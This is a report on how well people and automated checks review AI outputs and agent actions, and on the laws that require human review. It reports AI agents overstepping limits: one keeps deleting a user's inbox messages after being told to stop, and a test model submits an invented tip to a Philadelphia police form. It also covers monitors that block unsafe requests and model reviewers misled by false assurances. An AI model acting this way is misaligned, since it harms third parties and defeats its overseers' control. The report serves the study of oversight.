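Yan's results also help interpret the 93% figure for Claude Code. People who decided on every action approved about 94% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones, so they could tell the two apart. If only one in 50 prompts had been for an unrequested action, their overall approval rate would have been 93%.

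The simulated day took participants about 11 minutes. The money was imaginary and they received $10 whatever they approved, so real users might be more careful with their own bank accounts. But real users would see far more than 18 prompts, and repetition seemed to wear down Anthropic's testers.

### Showing what an action would lead to

In Yan's experiment, anyone who remembered the task could see from the approval prompt that an action went beyond it. Other requests look harmless on their own. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an outside contact only summary figures. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that contact a file. The contact and the file name look right, but the file contains details the user said to leave out.

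Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval prompt helps people notice when an agent's request breaks a restriction that the user has set. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media, and 20 used each of four prompts. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke a restriction, and some of these violations were apparent only from the earlier steps.

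| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequences linked to the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

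The last version put one statement directly above the buttons, explaining what the file contained and who would receive it. The statement left out whether sending the file would break the user's restriction, so the person still had to judge that.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the bare prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points with the linked statement. After adjustment, the linked statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, which includes no effect. People also understood the requests somewhat better with the statement and decided about five seconds faster, so it may be worth including even if its effect on approvals is small.

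People took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the bare one, and they refused slightly more of the legitimate requests, although that could be due to chance. These drawbacks matter more when unsafe requests are rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe, then at the rates in the experiment, people would approve five or six of them with the bare prompt and two or three with the linked statement. With the linked statement, they would also refuse about 140 legitimate requests instead of 83 and spend around nine hours on the decisions instead of four and a half. The extra time and refusals may be worthwhile for payments or messages to customers, but few people would accept them for every file an agent opens.

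The rates would probably not stay the same either, because people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, as the students who sorted blood cells did. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, approved it 86% of the time. Hossain's volunteers, who faced an unsafe request every other time, approved 55% of those requests even with the barest prompt. The tasks differed too much for a close comparison, but the gap is in the expected direction.

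The linked statement also did not reduce unsafe approvals when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven unsafe requests out of 30 with the statement and the same number with the plain log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

Every statement in the experiment was correct. In ordinary use, software would have to work out the consequences. Hossain and colleagues tested their own monitor separately, and it recognised 107 of 120 unsafe requests and raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate ones. They have not tested what people do when the statement is wrong or incomplete. A confident but mistaken statement could well be worse than a prompt without one, just as faulty warnings were worse than none for Lyell's medical students.

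The researchers also tried letting the monitor block requests without consulting anyone. One agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 in 120 test runs to six, and it completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block what it can recognise as unsafe and people should handle cases where it lacks evidence, with the prompt explaining what is missing.

### A false tip in a police inbox

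An approval prompt works only if software enforces the pause, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction to ask first. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

The lack of an enforced pause also explains how a false tip written by an AI model reached a police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that the company had not intended, including submitting a sensitive form. One form went to the Philadelphia Police Department. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18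 July 2026, the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the public tip form.

The model wrote in the tip that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that the page contained no description of a suspect and that the model left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic interprets the record as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but a detective who read the tip could not have known that.

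Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. In effect these were standing rules, and because they did not rule out submitting forms, the model could submit the tip. Similarly, actions outside the four categories ran automatically for Yan's rule-writers.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police learned of the tip only then, found it in the site's records, and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, which seems right for this one. But only the spam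 marking kept the tip from a detective, and police officials did not explain why the site marked it.

An approval prompt that displayed the text would probably have stopped this tip, because anyone who read it would have recognised that the witness was invented. But the process was automated, and a person approving forms on one random page after another would soon pay as little attention as Anthropic's testers did after their fiftieth prompt. Browser software that blocked all form submissions would not have required anyone's attention.

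A pause can also fail if the model has to judge when to stop. Search Engine Journal reported another test in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted several times by mistake because it predicted that one more confirmation page would follow.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models. Cutting off access is practical for tests, but an agent that books travel or answers e-mail has to reach real websites and people.

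## Can software decide which outputs a person must see?

People who have to approve everything soon stop reading closely. Selective review is meant to reserve their attention for the outputs most likely to be faulty or harmful.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, includes the example of a user who has authorised a model to pay a supplier's regular invoices of under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, the model must still stop and ask, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. The dollar limit caps the loss from one unreviewed mistake, and checking for changed bank details catches a common sign of invoice fraud. The user reviews one unusual invoice instead of dozens of ordinary ones.

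For letters, summaries and records, selective review has four steps.

1. Sort each output by how much harm a fault could do and whether anyone could undo it.
2. Run fixed checks, which are rules with a definite answer, such as whether a total equals the sum of the entries behind it.
3. Have a second AI model compare the output with its source and score how likely it is to be faulty.
4. Release the output, hold it until someone supplies what is missing, or send it to a reviewer.

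### Sorting by harm

An office might sort its outputs like this:

| Output | If it is wrong | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Notes shared among people who attended a meeting | Someone who was there can correct them | Releases them and adds some to an audit sample |
| Appointment letter to a tenant | The office can send another, but the tenant may miss the appointment | Releases it after a short delay if it passes every check |
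| Payment, refusal of a benefit or change of drug dose | The loss may be permanent | Sends it to a person every time |

The type of document is not always enough to decide whether a person must see it, because the same tool can draft a letter that confirms an appointment and one that cancels a treatment. Software can also look for content that would make an error more serious, such as a dose, a sum of money or a legal deadline. Leaving the sorting to the model that wrote the text would be risky. The model that sent the invented tip to the Philadelphia police was apparently producing example content, so it might well have classed the form as harmless.

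### Checks with a definite answer

A fixed software check applies the same rules to the thousandth letter as to the first. It can look for empty brackets or a missing section, and it can match names, dates and doses against the record. If the case file lists a hearing on 12 March and the letter gives 21 March, the software holds the letter for review. The check would miss a letter that gives the right date but wrongly says the tenant has to attend.

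Fixed checks suit derived metrics well because software can recalculate many of them from the source data. If a model reports expenses of £4,310 but the entries add up to £4,130, a few lines of code will catch the error, which a tired reader could easily miss. The check should use the original entries, not the table in the model's draft, since the model may have left out a row. Better still, the software can replace the model's figure with its own, so that nobody has to review it.

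Recalculation does not catch errors in the source data. Suppose a patient who is 1.75 m tall weighs 180 pounds (about 82 kg), but someone has entered the weight as 180 kg. The patient's body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) should be about 27, but the model and the check will both calculate 59. Comparing the entry with the patient's previous weight would catch the mistake. For a risk score, recalculation can confirm only that the program followed its formula.

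Rules could also cover some faults that doctors tend to miss, such as the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the children's hospital trial. Software could hold any draft that expands an abbreviation with more than one medical meaning and prompt the doctor to choose the right meaning.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) tested automated checks on new versions of a marketing assistant, not on individual messages. Before each release, software gave the new version a set of test questions and measured how many tasks it completed, whether it kept track of the conversation, how fast it was, whether it resisted unsafe requests, and how often it cited evidence when needed. The software then promoted the version, held it for engineers to examine, or rolled it back. Over 38 runs, it promoted 36, rolled back two and held none.

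Both rejected versions had completed every task. They failed because only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any, and the software would have released them without the citation check. That check did not test whether the sources supported the claims. Since the software never held a version for human review, the study provides no evidence on how well people handle borderline cases.

Maiorano then showed two people 60 individual responses, 20 that the software had failed and 40 that it had passed, without telling them which were which. The first person agreed with the software on 66.7% of the responses and the second on 63.3%, and they agreed with each other on 83.3%. Agreement with the software was little or no better than chance. The published figures imply that the first person rejected 30% of the responses that the software had failed and 15% of those it had passed, while the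 second rejected 10% of each group.

The software had failed 16 of the 20 for being too slow, and a person reading a response cannot tell how long it took to appear. The low agreement is therefore weak evidence against the checks, but it means passing them does little to show that the text is right. When Maiorano gave the same responses to a second AI model, it rejected nine of the 40 that the software had passed, for faults such as invented product features and answers that broke off partway.

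### When reading less catches more

Suppose an office produces 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty, and its reviewers have five hours to check them. If they read everything, they have 18 seconds per draft. A filter that sends them 80% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the sound ones would leave them 135 to read (40 + 95), with more than two minutes for each.

If, for illustration, the overloaded reviewers catch 40% of the faulty drafts they see, they stop 20 and let the other 30 go out. If the reviewers with fewer drafts catch 60%, they miss 16, and the filter has already released 10, so 26 go out. These reviewers may also become more alert because about 30% of the drafts they see are faulty instead of 5%, as the students who sorted blood cells did when cancer was more common.

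Selective review stops more faults than reading everything when

s × r > a

where s is the share of faulty drafts that the filter sends to reviewers, r is the share of those that reviewers catch, and a is the share they would catch if they read everything. In the example, s × r is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the advantage disappears once people who read everything catch at least 48%. An office that hired a second reviewer and raised the rate to 55% would let about 22 faults out, fewer than the filter does.

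The advantage also disappears if the filter sends the reviewer less than two thirds of the faulty drafts (0.40 ÷ 0.60). This could happen unnoticed if a new version of the model makes different mistakes. If that share drops from 80% to 65%, an average of 30.5 faulty drafts go out, slightly more than with full review.

Counting faults also ignores how serious they are. The filter releases 10 faulty drafts that nobody sees, and overloaded reviewers who read everything would catch four of them. Selective review stops eight more of the other 40 than reading everything would. If the faults the filter misses do, on average, more than twice as much harm as the rest, reading everything would be better. That is a strong reason to sort drafts by potential harm first and send the most serious to a person whatever the filter finds.

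Fixed checks can reduce the number of faulty drafts that go out more than better reviewers can. If 20 of the 50 faults are wrong totals and recalculation corrects all of them, only 30 remain for the filter and the reviewers, and about 16 go out instead of 26. To get the same result without recalculation, reviewers would have to catch 86% of the faulty drafts they see instead of 60%.

### A second model as reviewer

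Fixed checks miss errors of meaning, such as a postponed decision recorded as final. Anthropic's automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands it was given, but a dangerous command is easier to recognise than a wrong sentence in a plausible report.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced, then had the same model review them. In one review, the model worked in a fresh session and saw only the finished text. In another, it reviewed the text for a second time in a session that also contained the instructions, the drafting and the first review.

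The fresh session found 27.1% of the planted errors, and the second review in the same session found 22.7%. The fresh session also raised fewer false complaints, and the difference in a combined score for both measures was too large to attribute to chance. But the fresh session was not reliably better than a single review in the original session, which found 28.3%. Song claimed a broader advantage in an earlier version of the paper, but narrowed the claim because most of the advantage came from one of three runs and Song could not verify the records of another.

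Under either method, the model missed about seven errors in ten. In the fresh session, it found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the omissions. The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because the scoring software compared the fresh session's English comments with Korean descriptions of the errors.

The fresh session also made an average of 4.5 comments on each piece, of which only 1.4 matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real but unplanted errors. A filter that held any draft with a comment would probably hold nearly every draft. Song's experiment included no error-free texts, so it did not measure how often the model would pass a sound draft.

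Song also used the method on the paper itself. One fresh session found 15 errors, but a later one found that seven of the paper's 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. A fixed check that looks up each reference in a library catalogue would probably have caught all seven on the first pass.

Model reviewers do far better when they can see the evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant had recommended a restaurant that either met all of a customer's criteria or broke one. The restaurant reviews shown always included one that exposed the mistake. Across 4,551 judgments, the models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations. This is close to a best case because the errors were simple and the evidence was short. Still, it suggests that a second model reviewing a summary should also receive the interview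 transcript or clinical notes.

The models erred by rejecting correct work. Chen and colleagues varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked, without changing its recommendation or the evidence. As the assistant's account of its checks grew longer, the share of correct recommendations rejected by the model most prone to rejecting them rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The longer accounts barely affected the two most advanced models.

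If an office used the most suspicious model as its filter, people would have to review between 551 and 912 of its 950 sound drafts, which is not much better than reading everything. Before relying on a model reviewer, the office should test it on drafts known to be sound as well as on faulty ones. The office could also leave out the first model's description of its own checks, since that is not evidence.

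### Automation bias in the machine reviewer

Model reviewers can also defer to another tool, much as people do. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with 11 model configurations that looked for security flaws in code. The researchers gave them notes from an automatic analysis program and falsified some of the notes. The falsified notes were either false assurances that the code contained a safety check it lacked, or false alarms that a check was missing when it was there.

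False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models usually responded to an alarm by going to the relevant line and finding the check, but they more often repeated an assurance without looking further. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

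When the researchers asked the model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could have caught most of them. Like the programmers who checked badly but were still confident, it had not properly used the evidence available to it.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on one set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, a gain that could be due to chance. Checking each note in a separate request and then showing the model which notes the code contradicted worked better. In a test that the researchers had specified in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed code with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained six percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number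 of requests to the model.

The same problem could arise between steps of selective review. If the second model's input shows that a draft passed the fixed checks, the model may review the parts those checks covered, or the whole draft, less closely. An office could run the two steps separately and combine their results only when deciding whether to release the draft.

### What the model that writes the draft can do

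The model that writes a draft may have information that a reviewer lacks, such as which attachments it did not open. It can mark the claims it has not verified, list what it did not read, and request approval before sending anything. For example, a note could state that the model read three of five attachments and took the completion date from an e-mail without checking the contract, so the reviewer would know where to start.

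OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to decide. The October 2026 version asks models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that if a model compares job offers using a preference the user mentioned earlier, it should make that assumption visible so that the user can correct it.

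The Spec's examples show when a model should stop and ask. In one, a user asks a model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee. In another, a company's internal web page contains instructions to turn off two-step login and give outsiders administrator rights. The page may have been hacked, so the model has to ask before it changes any settings.

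thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry e-mail. The model can raise the point, but should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision. The new version also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. A rule like this would have applied to the false police tip, although Anthropic and not OpenAI made that model.

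However, the new Spec now also lets users override its rule about controlling and communicating side effects. thezvi regrets the change but reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Users of coding agents often turn off approval prompts, and some may turn off this protection for the same reason. thezvi also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers. Deciding whether to ask about a changed bank account is easy, but asking about every small assumption causes the same fatigue as approval prompts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while controlling side effects, so they will have to choose which of many assumptions to ask about.

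Evidence on how often models follow this guidance is limited. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering every section on text conversations in an earlier version of the Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, a possible source of bias. People had checked the grading instructions against sample answers.

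The test did not include agents that use other software, so it cannot show how often a model asks before it sends an e-mail. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations occur. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

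Software should therefore enforce the pause before sending, even if the model usually asks. It can also record which files the model opened, which is more dependable than the model's own list. Marks on unverified claims are worth having, but their effect may be modest because a model that is confidently wrong will not mark the mistake. Suppose that in the earlier example the model marks a doubtful claim in three of the 10 faulty drafts that the filter would have released, and the software sends those three to a reviewer as well. If reviewers catch 60% of the faulty drafts they see, about 24 faulty drafts would go out instead of 26.

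### Audits of what went out

In selective review, reviewers see only the drafts that the filter sends them. In the example, they find 24 faulty drafts, but the office can't infer from this that 10 of the 865 drafts the filter released are also faulty. To discover those, someone has to read a random sample of the released drafts.

An auditor who reads only a small sample may find no faulty drafts. If the auditor reads 100 of the 865 drafts, there is about a 29% chance that the sample contains none of the 10 faulty ones. If the auditor also misses 40% of the faults in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to about half. An office that took one clean audit as proof that the filter worked would often be wrong.

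Repeated audits are more informative. After ten such batches, the auditor would have read 1,000 of 8,650 released drafts and found about seven faulty ones. Allowing for faults the auditor missed, the office would estimate that about 100 of the released drafts were faulty, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40 to 210. The office would need planted errors or a second auditor to estimate how many faults the auditor misses.

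The sample has to be random, or at least include drafts that looked fine. In Maiorano's project, analysts periodically reviewed test outputs, but only those that the software had flagged as hostile or low in confidence. Reviewing only flagged outputs cannot reveal how often confident answers are wrong. The project did usefully turn the failures it found into new test questions. With these and other additions, the main set grew from 59 questions to 133. An office could likewise turn each type of fault a person finds in an audit into a permanent check.

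### Delay, recall and correction

Software can also hold an output for a set time and then send it unless someone objects. Many e-mail programs offer an undo button that works this way. A few seconds is enough to notice a wrong address but not to read a page of meeting notes, so notes might wait for an hour while the organiser gets a reminder. If 30% of organisers opened the notes in that hour and caught half of the faults, the delay would stop 15% of the faulty notes. Requiring sign-off would make every organiser open the notes, or at least click to approve them. A delay takes less effort, but the notes are sent even if nobody has checked them.

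Recalling an output depends on how quickly someone discovers the fault. Anthropic did not notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police for more than two months, and Apple withdrew its news summaries only after publishers complained. Giving recipients a visible way to report mistakes might speed up discovery, although they often cannot tell that anything is wrong.

The sender also needs to know where the text went, which is hard to trace once people have copied it into other documents, as doctors did in the Dutch hospital. Keeping each draft, each final version and a list of recipients would make outputs easier to recall and audit.

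Readers can still remember a false statement after it is removed from a file. The road-sign experiment did not test corrections, but it gives reason to doubt that replacing a document is enough. A correction notice should begin with the right information and name the decisions that the mistake could have affected. If a discharge summary wrongly listed a drug as current, the hospital needs to contact the family doctor directly, because a doctor who has already renewed the prescription has no reason to open the summary again.

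## What does the law count as human review?

Selective review can stop more faults than reading everything, but organisations are not always free to use it. Some laws require a person to take part in every decision of a certain kind, and others relax a rule once a person has checked the output. Lawmakers could require a reviewer's signature, time to read, competence, access to the source material, or proof that reviewers catch errors.

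### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and policing. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

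Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a statute, and describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency. The evidence suggests that awareness is weak protection. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could be wrong but usually followed its wrong instructions anyway.

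According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to give overseers competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include time, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) sets a minimum amount, so a clerk with a well-designed override button and 18 seconds per letter may have everything Article 14 lists.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Because either person can block a false match, this should catch more errors than the majority votes in Epping and colleagues' blood-cell study. If each person missed 40% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, 16% would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because people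 tend to miss the same difficult cases. Police, border and asylum authorities are likely to be among the main users, but the requirement does not apply to them where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The duties may never apply to some summarising tools, because the Act exempts certain systems that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment.

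### Scores that someone else relies on

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. European regulators' guidance adds that a "token gesture" by a person does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

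In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to some scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

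A score therefore still falls under Article 22 if a bank clerk signs off on the decision but nearly always follows the score. The court set no threshold, though the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. But a high rate of agreement is ambiguous, as it was for Claude Code's approval prompts. To show that its clerks were really deciding, a bank would need to know how many wrong scores they caught.

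The ruling concerned a probability score. An official may rely just as heavily on a written summary, but the court did not consider one.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 with new rules that took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

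The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, describes what human review should involve in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should step in while the outcome can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer should do this for every decision, and the organisation should record how. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

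Under selective review, a council's software might refuse some housing applications and send only the doubtful ones to an official. The refusals it issues by itself are solely automated. They can still be lawful, but the council must tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a person to intervene if they ask. Tighter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as religion or health, as asylum decisions often do. In effect, the council can check every refusal before sending it or check only those that applicants challenge, but the second approach depends on applicants noticing mistakes.

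LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that many decisions outside these rules still need human review under other laws. It recommends that review be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A screen with "approve" and "reject" buttons provides that opportunity even if nobody reads what is above them. Anthropic's testers also had that opportunity, and most of them approved the dangerous command.

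The ICO's explanation is not yet final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

In October the regulator also asked for evidence on AI agents. It cited human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging safeguard and accepted that extra notices and approval steps may add "friction" for users, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Requiring approval only for high-risk actions fits the evidence on fatigue better than requiring it for every step.

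### Patient messages and police reports in California

California's AB 3030 has been in force since January 2025, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed it as existing law in August. It covers clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients. Clinics must add a disclaimer that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. Neither is required if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider", according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

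The exemption gives hospitals a reason to have a licensed professional read each draft. The reader does not have to sign anything, open the patient's record or spend a minimum amount of time on the review. The signed papers in the children's hospital trial still contained nearly half of the drafts' errors, and papers like them would need no disclaimer. A family that found something odd in them would have no indication that software had written it.

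In August 2026 the legislature was considering another bill, AB 1979. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Bonta, who argued that keeping a person involved is "not a panacea". Bonta cited a 2023 study in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. As amended in July, the bill would require clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals keep "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when they use AI advice. The requirement could become an argument against impossible caseloads, but it would not test whether professionals use that judgment. The state nurses' association sponsored the bill. Opponents included the state hospital association, which wanted amendments, and Epic, whose records system supplied the drafts in the hospital studies of patient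 messages.

SB 524 requires more for police reports. *Penal Code section 13663*, as published by Public.Law, requires each AI-assisted report to name the program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the software and which footage was used to generate the report.

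Officers who sign Axon's standard statement confirm only that the report matches their recollection, so those who sign under the Californian law promise more. But the law does not require them to watch the footage before signing, so an officer who relies on memory may be vouching for details that came from the draft. Supporters of the software expect it to save time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), but replaying the video would use up much of any time saved.

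The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This presumably stops lawyers from presenting every correction as a change of story, which might otherwise discourage officers from correcting drafts.

### Summaries for Canadian judges

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published new guidelines on AI in courts on 20 October 2026. The first edition, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), opened with a ban on delegating judicial decisions. The second edition sorts uses of AI into permitted, limited and forbidden, according to *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026), a report by the Quebec legal news site Droit-inc.

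Judges may use AI to write summaries if they verify them. Using it to find inconsistencies in evidence is riskier and requires independent verification. Judges may not use AI to assess credibility or to decide questions of fact or law.

In practice these categories overlap. If a summary of two days of testimony leaves out the moment when a witness changed their story, the judge can miss an inconsistency without ever having asked the software to look for one. Checking for it means going back through the testimony. Having sat through the hearing may not be enough, since a faulty summary also misled the eyewitnesses in Sim and colleagues' study.

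An individual judge generally does not have to disclose using AI, though courts must be open about the systems they deploy. The lawyers in the case could probably quickly spot the moment missing from the summary, but they would not know the summary existed. They would see only the errors that reached the written reasons, and could appeal on those.

Quebec's courts had issued stricter guidelines in September, months after the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. According to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, judges may use AI to correct or translate their own text or to locate information in specified sources, but not to analyse or characterise facts. Using AI to summarise disputed testimony would probably break that rule. The courts also said that "no error can be attributed to the tool used."

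### What the rules ask for

The table compares the rules on the five possible demands. The Canadian entries follow Droit-inc's account.

| Rule | Signature | Time | Competence | Access to the source | Proof that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No minimum | Yes | Only help in interpreting the output | No |
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | No | No minimum | Yes | Relevant data | No |
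| UK rules, with draft guidance | No, but a record of the person's involvement | Review before the decision takes effect | Yes | Relevant data | No |
| California, patient messages | No | No minimum | Professional licence | No | No |
| California, police reports | Yes | No minimum | No | A log of the footage, which the officer need not watch | No, but the department keeps the first draft |
| Canadian Judicial Council, summaries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied by the duty to verify | Not mentioned |

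A reviewer can satisfy the first four columns and still miss most errors of a given kind, as the doctors in the children's hospital trial did with wrongly expanded abbreviations. Regulators could read the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight as a demand for evidence of how many errors reviewers catch, since it is hard to call oversight effective without knowing that. It is unclear whether they will, because they cannot enforce the requirement until December 2027.

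### Do oversight rules protect people or the system?

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that rules like these can do harm. The policies expect people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. They also let a government adopt a faulty or controversial tool without fixing it, because a person is nominally in charge. Vendors and agencies then escape responsibility, and the front-line worker who approved the output gets the blame.

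In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court accepted the tool because judges kept their discretion, but it did not require evidence that they could tell a wrong score from a right one.

Green's first premise holds better for some tasks than others. Doctors in the children's hospital trial removed most of the unsupported additions, and doctors in Kyoto improved the drafts they edited, but they had treated the patients or had the case material in front of them. An official with a risk score and a long queue of cases has neither advantage. Green said in 2025 that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*, University of Michigan news item).

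The second part of the argument depends on how much choice the reviewer has. A Quebec judge who decides to use AI can fairly bear the whole blame for its errors. A clerk whose employer supplies the drafts and sets the daily quota has much less control, and a rule that never attributes errors to the tool would mainly protect the people who bought it.

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that a signature serves not only to catch errors but also to identify someone who has to answer for the document, and that records let outsiders find out what went wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation backed SB 524 partly for these reasons. Its campaign page, *Tell Governor Newsom*, stressed the officer's signed verification and the preserved first draft, and called the bill an important first step while watchdogs struggle to learn where police use AI.

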